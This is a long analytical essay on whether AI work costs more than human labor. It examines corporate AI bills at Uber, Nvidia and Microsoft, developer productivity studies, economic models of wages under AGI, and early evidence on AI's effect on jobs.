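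If the draft has deeper problems and takes $180 to fix, the full cost is $216. The company then loses money by using AI, and only $6 of the cost relates to chips, power or water.

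## Why AI bills can rival payrolls

In METR's tests, inference for a software task cost a small fraction of what an engineer would charge. But in spring 2026 Uber ran through a year's AI budget in about four months, and an Nvidia executive said that computing cost more than his staff. People who think AI costs more than human labor usually cite these cases. The spending was real, but a company's total bill depends on how much AI it buys, so it doesn't show what AI costs for a given piece of work.

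### Nvidia's research team

The executive is Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning. He said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (26 April 2026) that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Rogelberg repeated the quotation in June, under a headline in which Catanzaro says AI is more expensive than paying human workers, without the words "for my team".

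Catanzaro's research team works on graphics, speech recognition and simulation, according to Goldman (2026) in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*. He also leads work on Nemotron, a family of AI models that Nvidia lets anyone download. Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* describes him as one of three vice presidents leading more than 500 technical staff on Nvidia's open models. Training a model takes a huge number of chips, and Nvidia couldn't hire people to do the work those chips do. The chips can therefore cost more than the staff without showing that people could do the same work for less, just as a big telescope can cost more than the astronomers who use it.

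At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting one H100 chip for a year costs about $24,000, so 21 of them cost more than a researcher paid $500,000. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that the three AI developers it studied, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on everything else combined, including salaries and marketing. Catanzaro's team seems to be typical of teams that build models.

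He didn't break the figure down, so it may include some AI that does work an employee would otherwise do. He told Goldman that his team uses AI "very deeply" and wants higher limits. But most of the compute is probably for research, which doesn't replace any employees.

### Uber, Microsoft and Gartner's forecast

Uber's case is closer to Hanke's subject, because its engineers were using AI for their ordinary work. The Information reported in April that Uber had used up its entire 2026 AI budget, mainly because of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. "I'm back to the drawing board," said Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga.

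Unless we know the size of the budget, we can conclude only that Uber guessed wrong. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone knew how popular coding agents would become. Uber had also encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible and ranked them on leaderboards, which people called "tokenmaxxing". An engineer can climb such a leaderboard by having an agent do useless work.

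Uber later limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026). An engineer who reached the limit on two tools would cost Uber $36,000 a year in AI, or about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for its American software engineers.

Microsoft's decision is even weaker evidence about the cost of AI relative to people, because the company replaced a competitor's AI with its own. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back* describes a plan to cancel most of the company's internal Claude Code licenses and move the developers to GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own AI coding tool. The change affected the division responsible for Windows and Microsoft 365. Microsoft's official reason was to consolidate its tools, though sources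 said that saving money before the end of the financial year was a major motive.

Gartner (2026) predicted on 24 June that AI coding costs would overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects developers to use far more tokens, sellers to charge by the token instead of by the user, and prices to rise as AI companies try to make a profit. The announcement doesn't include a salary figure or a calculation, and most of it is advice on controlling costs, which Gartner sells.

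AI spending per developer is still typically far below a developer's salary. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, cites Anthropic's figure of $150 to $250 a month for a typical developer using Claude Code. In Gartner's survey, nearly a quarter of technology leaders were spending $200 to $500 a month per developer, and about 6% were spending more than $2,000. If the average salary is $120,000 a year, or $10,000 a month, a company spending $500 a month per developer would have to spend 20 times as much to match it. To get there by the end of 2028, it would have to more than triple its spending every year.

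Outside software, the typical AI bill is tiny. The investor Tunguz quotes June 2026 figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI, while the top 1% of firms spent $7,449, or about $89,000 a year, which can rival payroll.

### Price times quantity

AI bills can grow even as token prices fall, if usage grows faster. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the price of tokens halved in a year while the number consumed grew by 450%. A company with those figures would buy 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, so its bill would be 2.75 times as big.

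Gartner expects AI coding to cost more than a salary, even though it forecast in March that the cost of running a very large model would fall by 90%. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, explains that Gartner expects agents to use far more tokens per task and AI companies to keep part of the saving.

Comparing the bill with payroll can be even more misleading. Suppose a company replaces nine of its ten clerks, who cost $60,000 each, with AI at $20,000 per clerk replaced. It now spends $180,000 on AI and $60,000 on staff. Its AI bill is three times its payroll, but its total cost has fallen from $600,000 to $240,000. Amos Bar-Joseph, who runs Swan AI, boasted about his Anthropic bill for roughly this reason, saying he was "scaling with intelligence, not headcount". If Hanke were wrong, one would expect a high ratio of AI spending to pay.

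Whether AI spending is worthwhile depends on what the company gets for it. If an engineer who earns $200,000 a year starts using $250,000 of AI a year, the total annual cost rises to $450,000. If the engineer's output triples, the amount of work the engineer used to do in a year now costs $150,000, a quarter less than before. If output rises by only 30%, the same amount of work costs about $346,000.

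AI lowers the cost per unit only if

percentage rise in output > AI spending ÷ pay

In this example, output has to rise by more than 125%. With $20,000 of AI, it would have to rise by only 10%.

### How much more developers produce

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a customer support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year. The company didn't limit how many tokens anyone could use. The measure of output was the *pull request*, a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is added.

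Claude Code spending per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. This 20-fold increase is as big as the one Gartner's forecast may require, although it started from almost nothing. Monthly pull requests per active developer grew by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because part of that rise may have had other causes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

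They also found that spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold, but developer pay is a much larger part of the cost. At an assumed $200,000 a year, each pull request in early 2025 cost about $786 in pay. If output rose 1.46 times, each one now costs $538 in pay and $28 in Claude Code, for a total of $566, down more than a quarter.

The 1.46 figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. But at $856 a month, AI needs to raise output by only about 5% to pay for itself.

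A bigger worry is the quality of the extra pull requests. The median one grew from 35 lines to 61, so they weren't just smaller pieces of the same work, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. If they miss problems, the company may have postponed some costs, which wouldn't show up in the AI bill or the count of pull requests.

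Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output closer to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted AI with a similar developer a year earlier. Developers with the full range of AI tools recorded 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

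Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release, and AI-written code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, the two would be like left and right shoes. For a single stage of production in which code (C) and human effort (H) start out equally important, their figure gives

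output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, output is 1. Tripling the code raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. After the first few increases, more tokens add almost no output unless AI also takes over some of the human part.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four big app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but people weren't using new apps any more than before in the first three months after launch. Judged by use, the extra output was worth very little. That test seems too harsh for most companies, because the study doesn't cover software that businesses write for themselves, and one company can gain users from another even if the total stays the same.

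The table applies the 30% and 46% increases to an engineer who earns $200,000. It is only a rough guide because the figures for the bills and the gains come from different sources.

| Yearly AI spending per person | Rise in output needed | Cost per unit if output rises 30% | Cost per unit if output rises 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000, the top of Anthropic's typical range | 1.5% | $156,000 | $139,000 |
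| $10,300, at the company He and colleagues studied | 5% | $162,000 | $144,000 |
| $36,000, Uber's limit for two tools | 18% | $182,000 | $162,000 |
| $89,000, the top 1% of firms | 45% | $223,000 | $198,000 |
| $250,000, the example above | 125% | $346,000 | $308,000 |

The measured gains are much closer to 30% than to a tripling, so spending $250,000 on AI for one engineer would probably be a waste of money. But hardly any company spends that much. At typical spending levels, even a 30% rise in output makes AI a bargain, if the extra output is worth having.

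A single project could still differ greatly from these averages. Suppose rewriting a large program would take five engineers a year without AI. One engineer using AI does it in three and a half months, with an AI bill of $120,000.

At $200,000 a year, three and a half months of that engineer's time costs about $58,000, so the AI costs about twice as much as the engineer. Together they cost about $178,000, while the five engineers would have cost $1 million, so the company still saves about $822,000. However, the AI hasn't replaced anyone if the company would never have paid five engineers to do the rewrite.

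Jensen Huang said in March that he would be alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens. His company, Nvidia, would sell many of the chips needed to process them. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) tests whether any such rule for token spending makes sense by simulating teams of developers and AI agents. The simulation counts pay, tokens and the damage from bugs that reach customers, and searches for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios.

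Herbold found no single budget that suits every team. Teams with very capable agents usually cost less than teams of people alone, but teams with weak agents had no consistent advantage. Capability mattered more than token prices because better agents made fewer bugs and needed less supervision. Bugs that reached customers were the largest cost, and 61% of spending on agents went to finding bugs.

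In Herbold's model, the cheapest team still spent more on developers than on agents unless the project had to move very fast. This supports Hanke less than it might seem to, because it follows partly from the model's assumptions that people own the code and have to supervise most kinds of agent. The finding also compares spending, not headcount, so a team could spend more on developers than on AI and still employ half as many developers as it used to.

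### How companies have cut their bills

If AI cost more than people for the same work, one would expect companies with alarming bills to give some of the work back to people. Uber and Microsoft didn't do that. Microsoft switched tools, and by August AI agents accounted for more than 70% of Uber's pull requests. (Meta did cut staff partly to offset its other investments, which is the opposite response.)

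Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, explains what Uber did instead. It breaks its bill into six numbers that multiply together:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

Uber wants the first two to grow, so it worked on the others. It now sends simpler jobs to cheaper models, and engineers can see what a session is costing while they work. One database query used 1.4 million tokens because the agent read all the results itself. When the agent wrote a short program to handle them, the same query took about 900 tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the cost fell from $7 to less than half a cent.

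Uber also saved money on the pauses between engineers' replies. A model has to process the whole conversation again at every turn, and Anthropic charges less when it can reread a stored copy. Storing a copy for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price of processing the text, storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price, and rereading it costs a tenth. If an engineer takes ten minutes to reply each time, the five-minute copy expires before each reply, and three turns cost 3.75 times the normal price. With the one-hour copy, they cost 2.2 times the normal price.

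From February to August, weekly requests to Uber's agents rose 9.4-fold, while total spending has been roughly stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell 34% from its peak. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that the company's technology chief also credited experiments with open-weight models for the lower bills. These are Uber's own figures, but they suggest a good part of the spring bill was waste. The monthly limit also seems fairly flexible, since managers can approve more.

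Sellers have also changed how they charge. Anthropic moved business customers from flat fees to per-token pricing, and The Information reported that many firms were struggling with the change. Willison uses about $2,000 of tokens a month from Anthropic and OpenAI but pays only $200 because he has individual subscriptions, which large companies can no longer buy. A company that lost a similar discount would pay ten times as much for the same usage.

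Uber still hasn't shown what it gets for the money. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect heavier use of AI with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said. Medisetty writes that Uber tracks what each of its automated agents costs per completed pull request and how often people have to reverse the work. Those figures would be much more useful than the total bill for judging whether AI is cheaper than an engineer, but Uber's account doesn't include them.

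## Whether costly AI would protect jobs and wages

If Hanke is right that AI costs more than people for most work, most people would keep their jobs, since few employers pay extra for the same result. But their wages could still fall, because a person can be cheaper than AI at $30 an hour or at $3.

Hanke attributes AI's cost to water, power and physical capital. The price of a scarce resource also depends on what else buyers could use it for, and the best-known argument that scarcity protects jobs relies on this.

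### How people could keep jobs that AI does better

The economist Noah Smith made that argument in March 2024 in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs.

The argument depends on *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative someone gives up by using a resource one way rather than another. Smith borrows a textbook example of an investor who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway. Suppose an hour of the investor's dealmaking is worth $1,000, and a secretary paid $30 an hour needs two hours to type letters the investor could type in one. Typing them would cost the investor $1,000 in lost deals, while the secretary costs $60. The secretary has a *comparative advantage* in typing, meaning a lower opportunity cost.

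Compute limits AI just as hours limit the investor. In Smith's example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an appointment and a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 of value by running an AI electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor sees the patient.

Robert Brunner, a business professor, turns this into a firm prediction, writing in *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (2026) that "as long as compute is costly, human roles will persist". Smith claims much less. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he complained that readers had missed the conditions. He had said only that good jobs for everyone were possible, provided something limits AI without also limiting people.

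### The ceiling on wages

Suppose the most valuable use of compute is designing drugs, and drug companies will pay $500 an hour for a unit of it. If AI needs a tenth of a unit to do an hour of clerical work, that work costs $50 an hour, so employers hire a clerk at $30 instead. Employers would still hire the clerk even if the unit used so little water and power that it cost only $20 an hour to supply, because demand from drug companies would keep its price at $500.

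Now suppose that so many data centers open that the price of a unit falls to $100. AI clerical work costs $10 an hour, and no employer will pay a clerk more than that for the same work. In general:

highest wage = price of compute × compute needed to do an hour of the person's work

When a unit costs $500, the ceiling is $50, which is above the clerk's wage and doesn't affect it. The ceiling falls to the clerk's wage when a unit costs $300. Below that price, the clerk can keep the job only by accepting lower pay, which may be illegal. For example, if the minimum wage is $15 and AI does the work for $10, the clerk loses the job.

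If better software makes AI ten times as efficient at everything, an hour of clerical work takes only a hundredth of a unit, but a unit also designs ten times as many drugs. If drug companies would pay the old price for every design, a unit is now worth $5,000 and the hour of clerical work still costs $50. The ceiling falls only when demand for the most valuable uses starts to be met and each additional drug design is worth less than the one before.

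Technologists often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap compute will get. He replies that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. He is right that compute will have a price as long as its supply is limited. But a limited supply doesn't guarantee the price above $300 that the clerk needs.

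The price of the same AI work has fallen fast, which suggests that demand from the most valuable uses hasn't kept routine AI work expensive so far. If buyers with very valuable uses had been competing for all the compute, its owners would have charged higher rents and kept much of that saving. This is only weak evidence against Smith, though, because AI couldn't do most jobs in those years, so there were fewer valuable uses for the compute.

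Compute could become scarce enough for Hanke's argument to matter. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models. Running day and night, they would work about as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 3.5 billion workers worldwide. But an agent may do much more or much less in an hour than a person, and the same chips could run billions of agents using efficient open models.

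### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out where this leads in the long run in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that we develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

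Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if, without more of it, either the economy eventually stops growing or the work's value rises without limit. Energy production is a likely example. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is *supplementary* and can stay the same size while everything else grows. Restrepo proves that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

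If only people did some bottleneck work, their limited numbers would hold back the whole economy, so it would be worth adding AI to that work. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that AI and people should each specialize. Restrepo compares the situation to trade between a huge country and a tiny one. The tiny country specializes, but the huge one makes both goods, and its costs set their prices.

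In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy ends up with

output = A × (C + H)

Here C is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everybody's work, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. If replacing an hour of someone's work would take a tenth of a unit of compute, that person earns a tenth of A per hour. The wage therefore equals the cost of replacing the worker, which was only an upper limit in the clerk's example. People whose supplementary work AI doesn't do earn less than it would cost to replace them, which is why nobody has replaced them.

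Workers' share of all income is H / (C + H). If C is nine times H, they get a tenth, and if C is 999 times H, they get a thousandth. This can happen without their wages falling, because nearly all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

When compute is the limit on automation, the price of compute in the model falls as supply grows but levels off at A. This supports Smith's view that compute never becomes worthless, but not his claim that its opportunity cost rises without limit. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. New knowledge then keeps raising what a unit of compute can produce, so his equations imply that wages rise too, even as workers' share of income approaches zero.

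Restrepo's most reassuring result is that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He concedes that this argument fails if the zone needs other scarce resources, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He also compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, and Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply in *Discussion* that workers might still lose in the move from today's partial automation to full automation.

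Some of their objections support Hanke's claim. Many tasks would cost far more with AI than with people, and if that cost falls slowly, companies may not find it worth buying the compute to automate them. Growth in compute could then stall long before Restrepo's end state. One of their examples is now out of date. In 2025 they cited the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which people averaged 62% and the best AI had scored 16%. By November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, had recorded an AI score of 95.8%.

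### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, helps explain how workers could lose. Its model divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Each year, machines become able to do harder tasks. The tasks depend on each other, like the stages of building a car, so doing much more of one is little use without the rest. Automation therefore raises wages at first, because machines do plenty of the automated tasks and the tasks that still need people limit total output.

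Wages fall when too many people have to share too few remaining tasks. Beyond a certain point, people have to go back to tasks that machines can also do, and they earn only what a machine would. They reach that point when the automated share of tasks equals

K / (K + L)

In an automated task, one unit of capital, such as machines or compute, does as much as one unit of labor. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor, and with machines doing 61% of tasks. Without new investment, labor would stop being scarce once machines did 82% of tasks. Investment raises that threshold, so wages depend on how fast machines are built compared with how fast new tasks are found for them.

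| Scenario | Tasks automated | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise about as fast as output, which grows by 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many very quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

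The starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, which falls by nearly two-thirds, to 0.5, in the collapse. In this model, people would also earn 0.5 with no automation. The result is therefore consistent with Restrepo's. Workers end up no worse off than they would be without automation, but much worse off than they are today.

The model leaves out much of the argument about cost, because it assumes that machines are equally efficient at every task they can do. Korinek and Suh come closer to Hanke's concern in an extension about compute. If AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, there won't be enough compute for them at first, so people go on doing them, which delays the fall in wages. Wages fall as companies add compute, then rise again once people have all moved to tasks that AI can't do, provided there are such tasks.

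Smith objects that whether wages soar or collapse depends on an edge case, namely whether a few tasks that only people can do remain at the end. That possibility may be less marginal than he suggests. Thompson and colleagues doubt that AI could replace athletes, because much of what people pay to watch is human struggle. Korinek and Suh think societies may want to keep human judges and priests, and they find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. In that case, jobs would survive because people prefer to have humans do them, whatever AI costs.

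Scarce compute also makes the change more gradual. In Restrepo's model, if compute is the main limit, companies automate each task only when it becomes worth the compute, and wages don't drop suddenly. If compute is plentiful and the only limit is what AI can do, pay for an occupation drops abruptly when AI masters the occupation's last task. So even if scarce compute doesn't save a job permanently, it may give the worker more time to find another.

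### Wages too low to live on

Comparative advantage doesn't set a minimum wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AGI would act like an enormous increase in the number of workers, and that land and other scarce resources wouldn't grow to match. An example with invented exponents shows how large the effect could be:

output = A × labor^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

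The wage is what one more worker adds to output, so with a fixed amount of land it's proportional to A × labor^(−0.4) × capital^0.3, where A is the level of technology. If AGI multiplies the supply of labor by 100 and nothing else changes, a $30 wage falls to about $4.75. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage falls only to about $19. A would then have to rise by 58% to bring the wage back to $30.

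Barnett thinks technology could do this for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which looks physically impossible. As progress slows, AIs will compete with people for land and energy. Without AGI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long because starvation reduces the number of workers, but with AGI they could fall to the cost of running an AI. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

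Smith takes this danger seriously and gives horses as an example. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but stables took up city land that was worth more for other uses. He thinks people are safer because AI has its own bottlenecks. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices haven't changed much, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. He also expects governments to step in if AI starts to take the land and energy people need. In his 2026 repost, he supports some legal limit on data centers for this reason.

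Restrepo replies that wages and income from land combined would still rise even if wages alone fell, but this would do little for tenants, who don't receive the income from land. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) similarly argue in *Life after work* that most people could become much richer while their wages collapse, because they have other sources of income. This is a good reply to the fear of mass poverty if people own investments or the state shares out the gains, but it doesn't support Hanke's claim that jobs will survive.

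Barnett's odds are a guess. The argument holds only if AI can do all work and is cheap enough to run in vast numbers. If AI stays as expensive as Hanke expects, the ceiling on wages stays high and wages can't fall this far.

### When cheaper AI creates jobs

Hanke's argument assumes that cheaper AI is worse for workers, but it can help them if it does only part of the job. For example, a design firm charges $300 for a room plan that takes a designer ten hours at $30 an hour. With AI, the designer needs only four hours, which cost $120, and the AI costs $30. Competition brings the price down to $150, and customers buy more plans.

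*Demand elasticity* measures how strongly sales respond to price. If it's 1, halving the price doubles sales, and if it's 2, sales quadruple. The firm now needs 40% as many hours for each plan, so it has to sell at least 2.5 times as many to keep all its designers busy. With a constant elasticity, employment rises if

elasticity > ln(old hours ÷ new hours) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

For the design firm this is ln 2.5 / ln 2, or about 1.3. If it used to sell 1,000 plans a year, which took 10,000 hours of work, the results would be:

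| Demand elasticity | Hours of work if AI costs $30 a plan | Hours of work if AI is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,657 | 6,325 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 25,000 |

At every elasticity in the table, the firm employs designers for more hours when AI is free than when it has to pay for it. Once a company uses AI for part of the work, a higher AI cost only raises the company's price and drives customers away. With an elasticity of 1, AI at $30 a plan eliminates a fifth of the designers' hours, while free AI eliminates none.

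Brunner makes the same general point with spreadsheets, which made calculation cheap and gave accountants more work. But demand doesn't always grow this much. The furniture shop won't receive more complaints just because it can answer them cheaply. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four checkout machines that need one person to watch them. Automatic checkout doesn't make people buy four times as many groceries.

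Elastic demand can't preserve an occupation if AI does the whole job, because extra demand for plans creates no work for designers when each plan takes none of their time. They would have to move to other work. Korinek said in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* that AI may learn the new jobs as well, leaving people "nothing to switch to". That outcome depends on AI being cheap enough to do the new jobs, so scarce AI would help workers in this case.

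### When companies pay more for AI than for people

An AI can also replace workers who cost less than it does if it works faster. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims after a storm. Staff would process them in six weeks for $300,000, while AI would take a day and cost $500,000, or $20 more per claim. If the delay would cost the insurer $25 per claim in hotel bills and lost customers, AI is cheaper overall.

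AI can also be worth paying more for if it does better work. Restrepo imagines a medical AI that uses vast amounts of compute and outperforms any doctor, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from it for the sake of "the human touch". Many parents would pay several times a doctor's fee for it. A hospital that bought such a system might employ fewer doctors despite an enormous compute bill.

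These buyers would keep a worker only if AI cost more than the wage plus whatever its extra speed or quality is worth to them. That extra value is probably small in routine office work, since few people need a refund letter urgently. It could be much larger in medicine, or in research where the first company to make a discovery gets the patent.

### What scarcity can protect

Scarce compute protects both the job and the wage as long as AI costs more than the worker, even after accounting for the value to the employer of any extra speed or quality AI provides. Hanke is right about that case. Once AI costs less for the same work, scarce compute can still preserve the job, but only at a lower wage that is legal and enough to live on. If AI also makes land and energy too expensive for ordinary people, the job may not be worth having.

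In the near term, AI may affect pay less than these models suggest. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes the economy 32% bigger by 2030. In that case, wages in office and other mental work are only 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and other wages grow faster than they otherwise would. These scenarios come from one AI company, but they illustrate how workers can gain while there is still plenty of work that AI doesn't do.

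The ceiling also varies widely between jobs. If compute costs $100 a unit, a clerk whose hour of work would take AI a tenth of a unit can't earn more than $10 an hour. A plumber whose hour of work would take two units, including the cost of running a robot, could charge up to $200. At that price, scarce compute would protect the plumber's wage but not the clerk's.

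## What has happened to jobs so far, and whether cost explains it

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by the end of 2026. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of everyone on a payroll. In November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits fell to its lowest on record. We would expect this if Hanke were right, but also if AI were cheap but unreliable, or if it were cheap and reliable but companies hadn't yet started using it.

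### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who updated it in August. It uses records from the payroll provider ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

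In this study, an occupation is "exposed" if a language model could take over many of its tasks. Earlier researchers produced the ratings by having GPT-4 judge the tasks in the O\*NET database. An occupation can therefore count as exposed even if nobody in it uses AI. The economists sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

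The gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs didn't leave or lose them any faster than other young people did. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task outright, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as a helper. That pattern is probably the best reason to suspect AI, since higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce it.

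There are also good reasons to doubt that AI is the cause. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may be hurting graduates, or AI may be hurting them, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect. Exposed jobs for the young also boomed during the pandemic. They have fallen by about 30 points relative to other jobs since mid-2020, but roughly 13 of those points only reversed the boom. A national survey shows a gap of just 2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The economists call their findings descriptive and say they don't establish that AI is the cause.

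Even at face value, the effect is small for the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs therefore come to little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample.

### Why other studies find less

In an essay published in July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported no effect of AI on unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not fared worse than other workers. *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (凤凰网, 2026; roughly "Anthropic: AI has not raised unemployment") adds that job advertisements for software engineers had rebounded since May 2025, by more than the average for other jobs.

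Anthropic's definition of exposure is narrower than Stanford's. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic's definition combines what language models could do with what people use them for, and gives more weight to automated and work-related uses. An AI company has an interest in reassuring people about jobs, although Anthropic's chief executive has spent much of the past two years warning people about job losses.

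McCrory and the Stanford economists could both be right. Official statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count toward any occupation's unemployment rate. If companies stop hiring junior analysts, the payroll data show fewer junior analysts, but the would-be analysts may be working in cafés and so not count as unemployed. McCrory accepts that hiring of young people has softened in exposed jobs, but he points out that hiring has slowed everywhere since 2022, which always affects newcomers first.

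The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, tracks the *occupational mix*, the share of workers in each occupation. Its researchers write in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the jobs most at risk. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October update found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment. This is good evidence against a large effect, but a shift of around 1% among the youngest workers could easily go undetected.

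Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing jobs faster. This result is harder to reconcile with McCrory's. Some of the disagreement may arise because Kaymak measures exposure by what AI can do, while McCrory measures it partly by what people do with AI.

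The evidence on new graduates is just as mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in their unemployment in summer 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI was initially down by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors, which reduces average earnings without adding to unemployment.

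Pay matters here because people might keep their jobs only by costing less to employ. The Stanford economists found little difference in base pay between exposed and other jobs. By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found weaker wage growth but no loss of jobs in occupations that use AI heavily. But the slowdown was concentrated among service workers and the lowest paid, which is surprising if language models caused it.

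*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the largest estimate of missing jobs, which is also based on the crudest comparison. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

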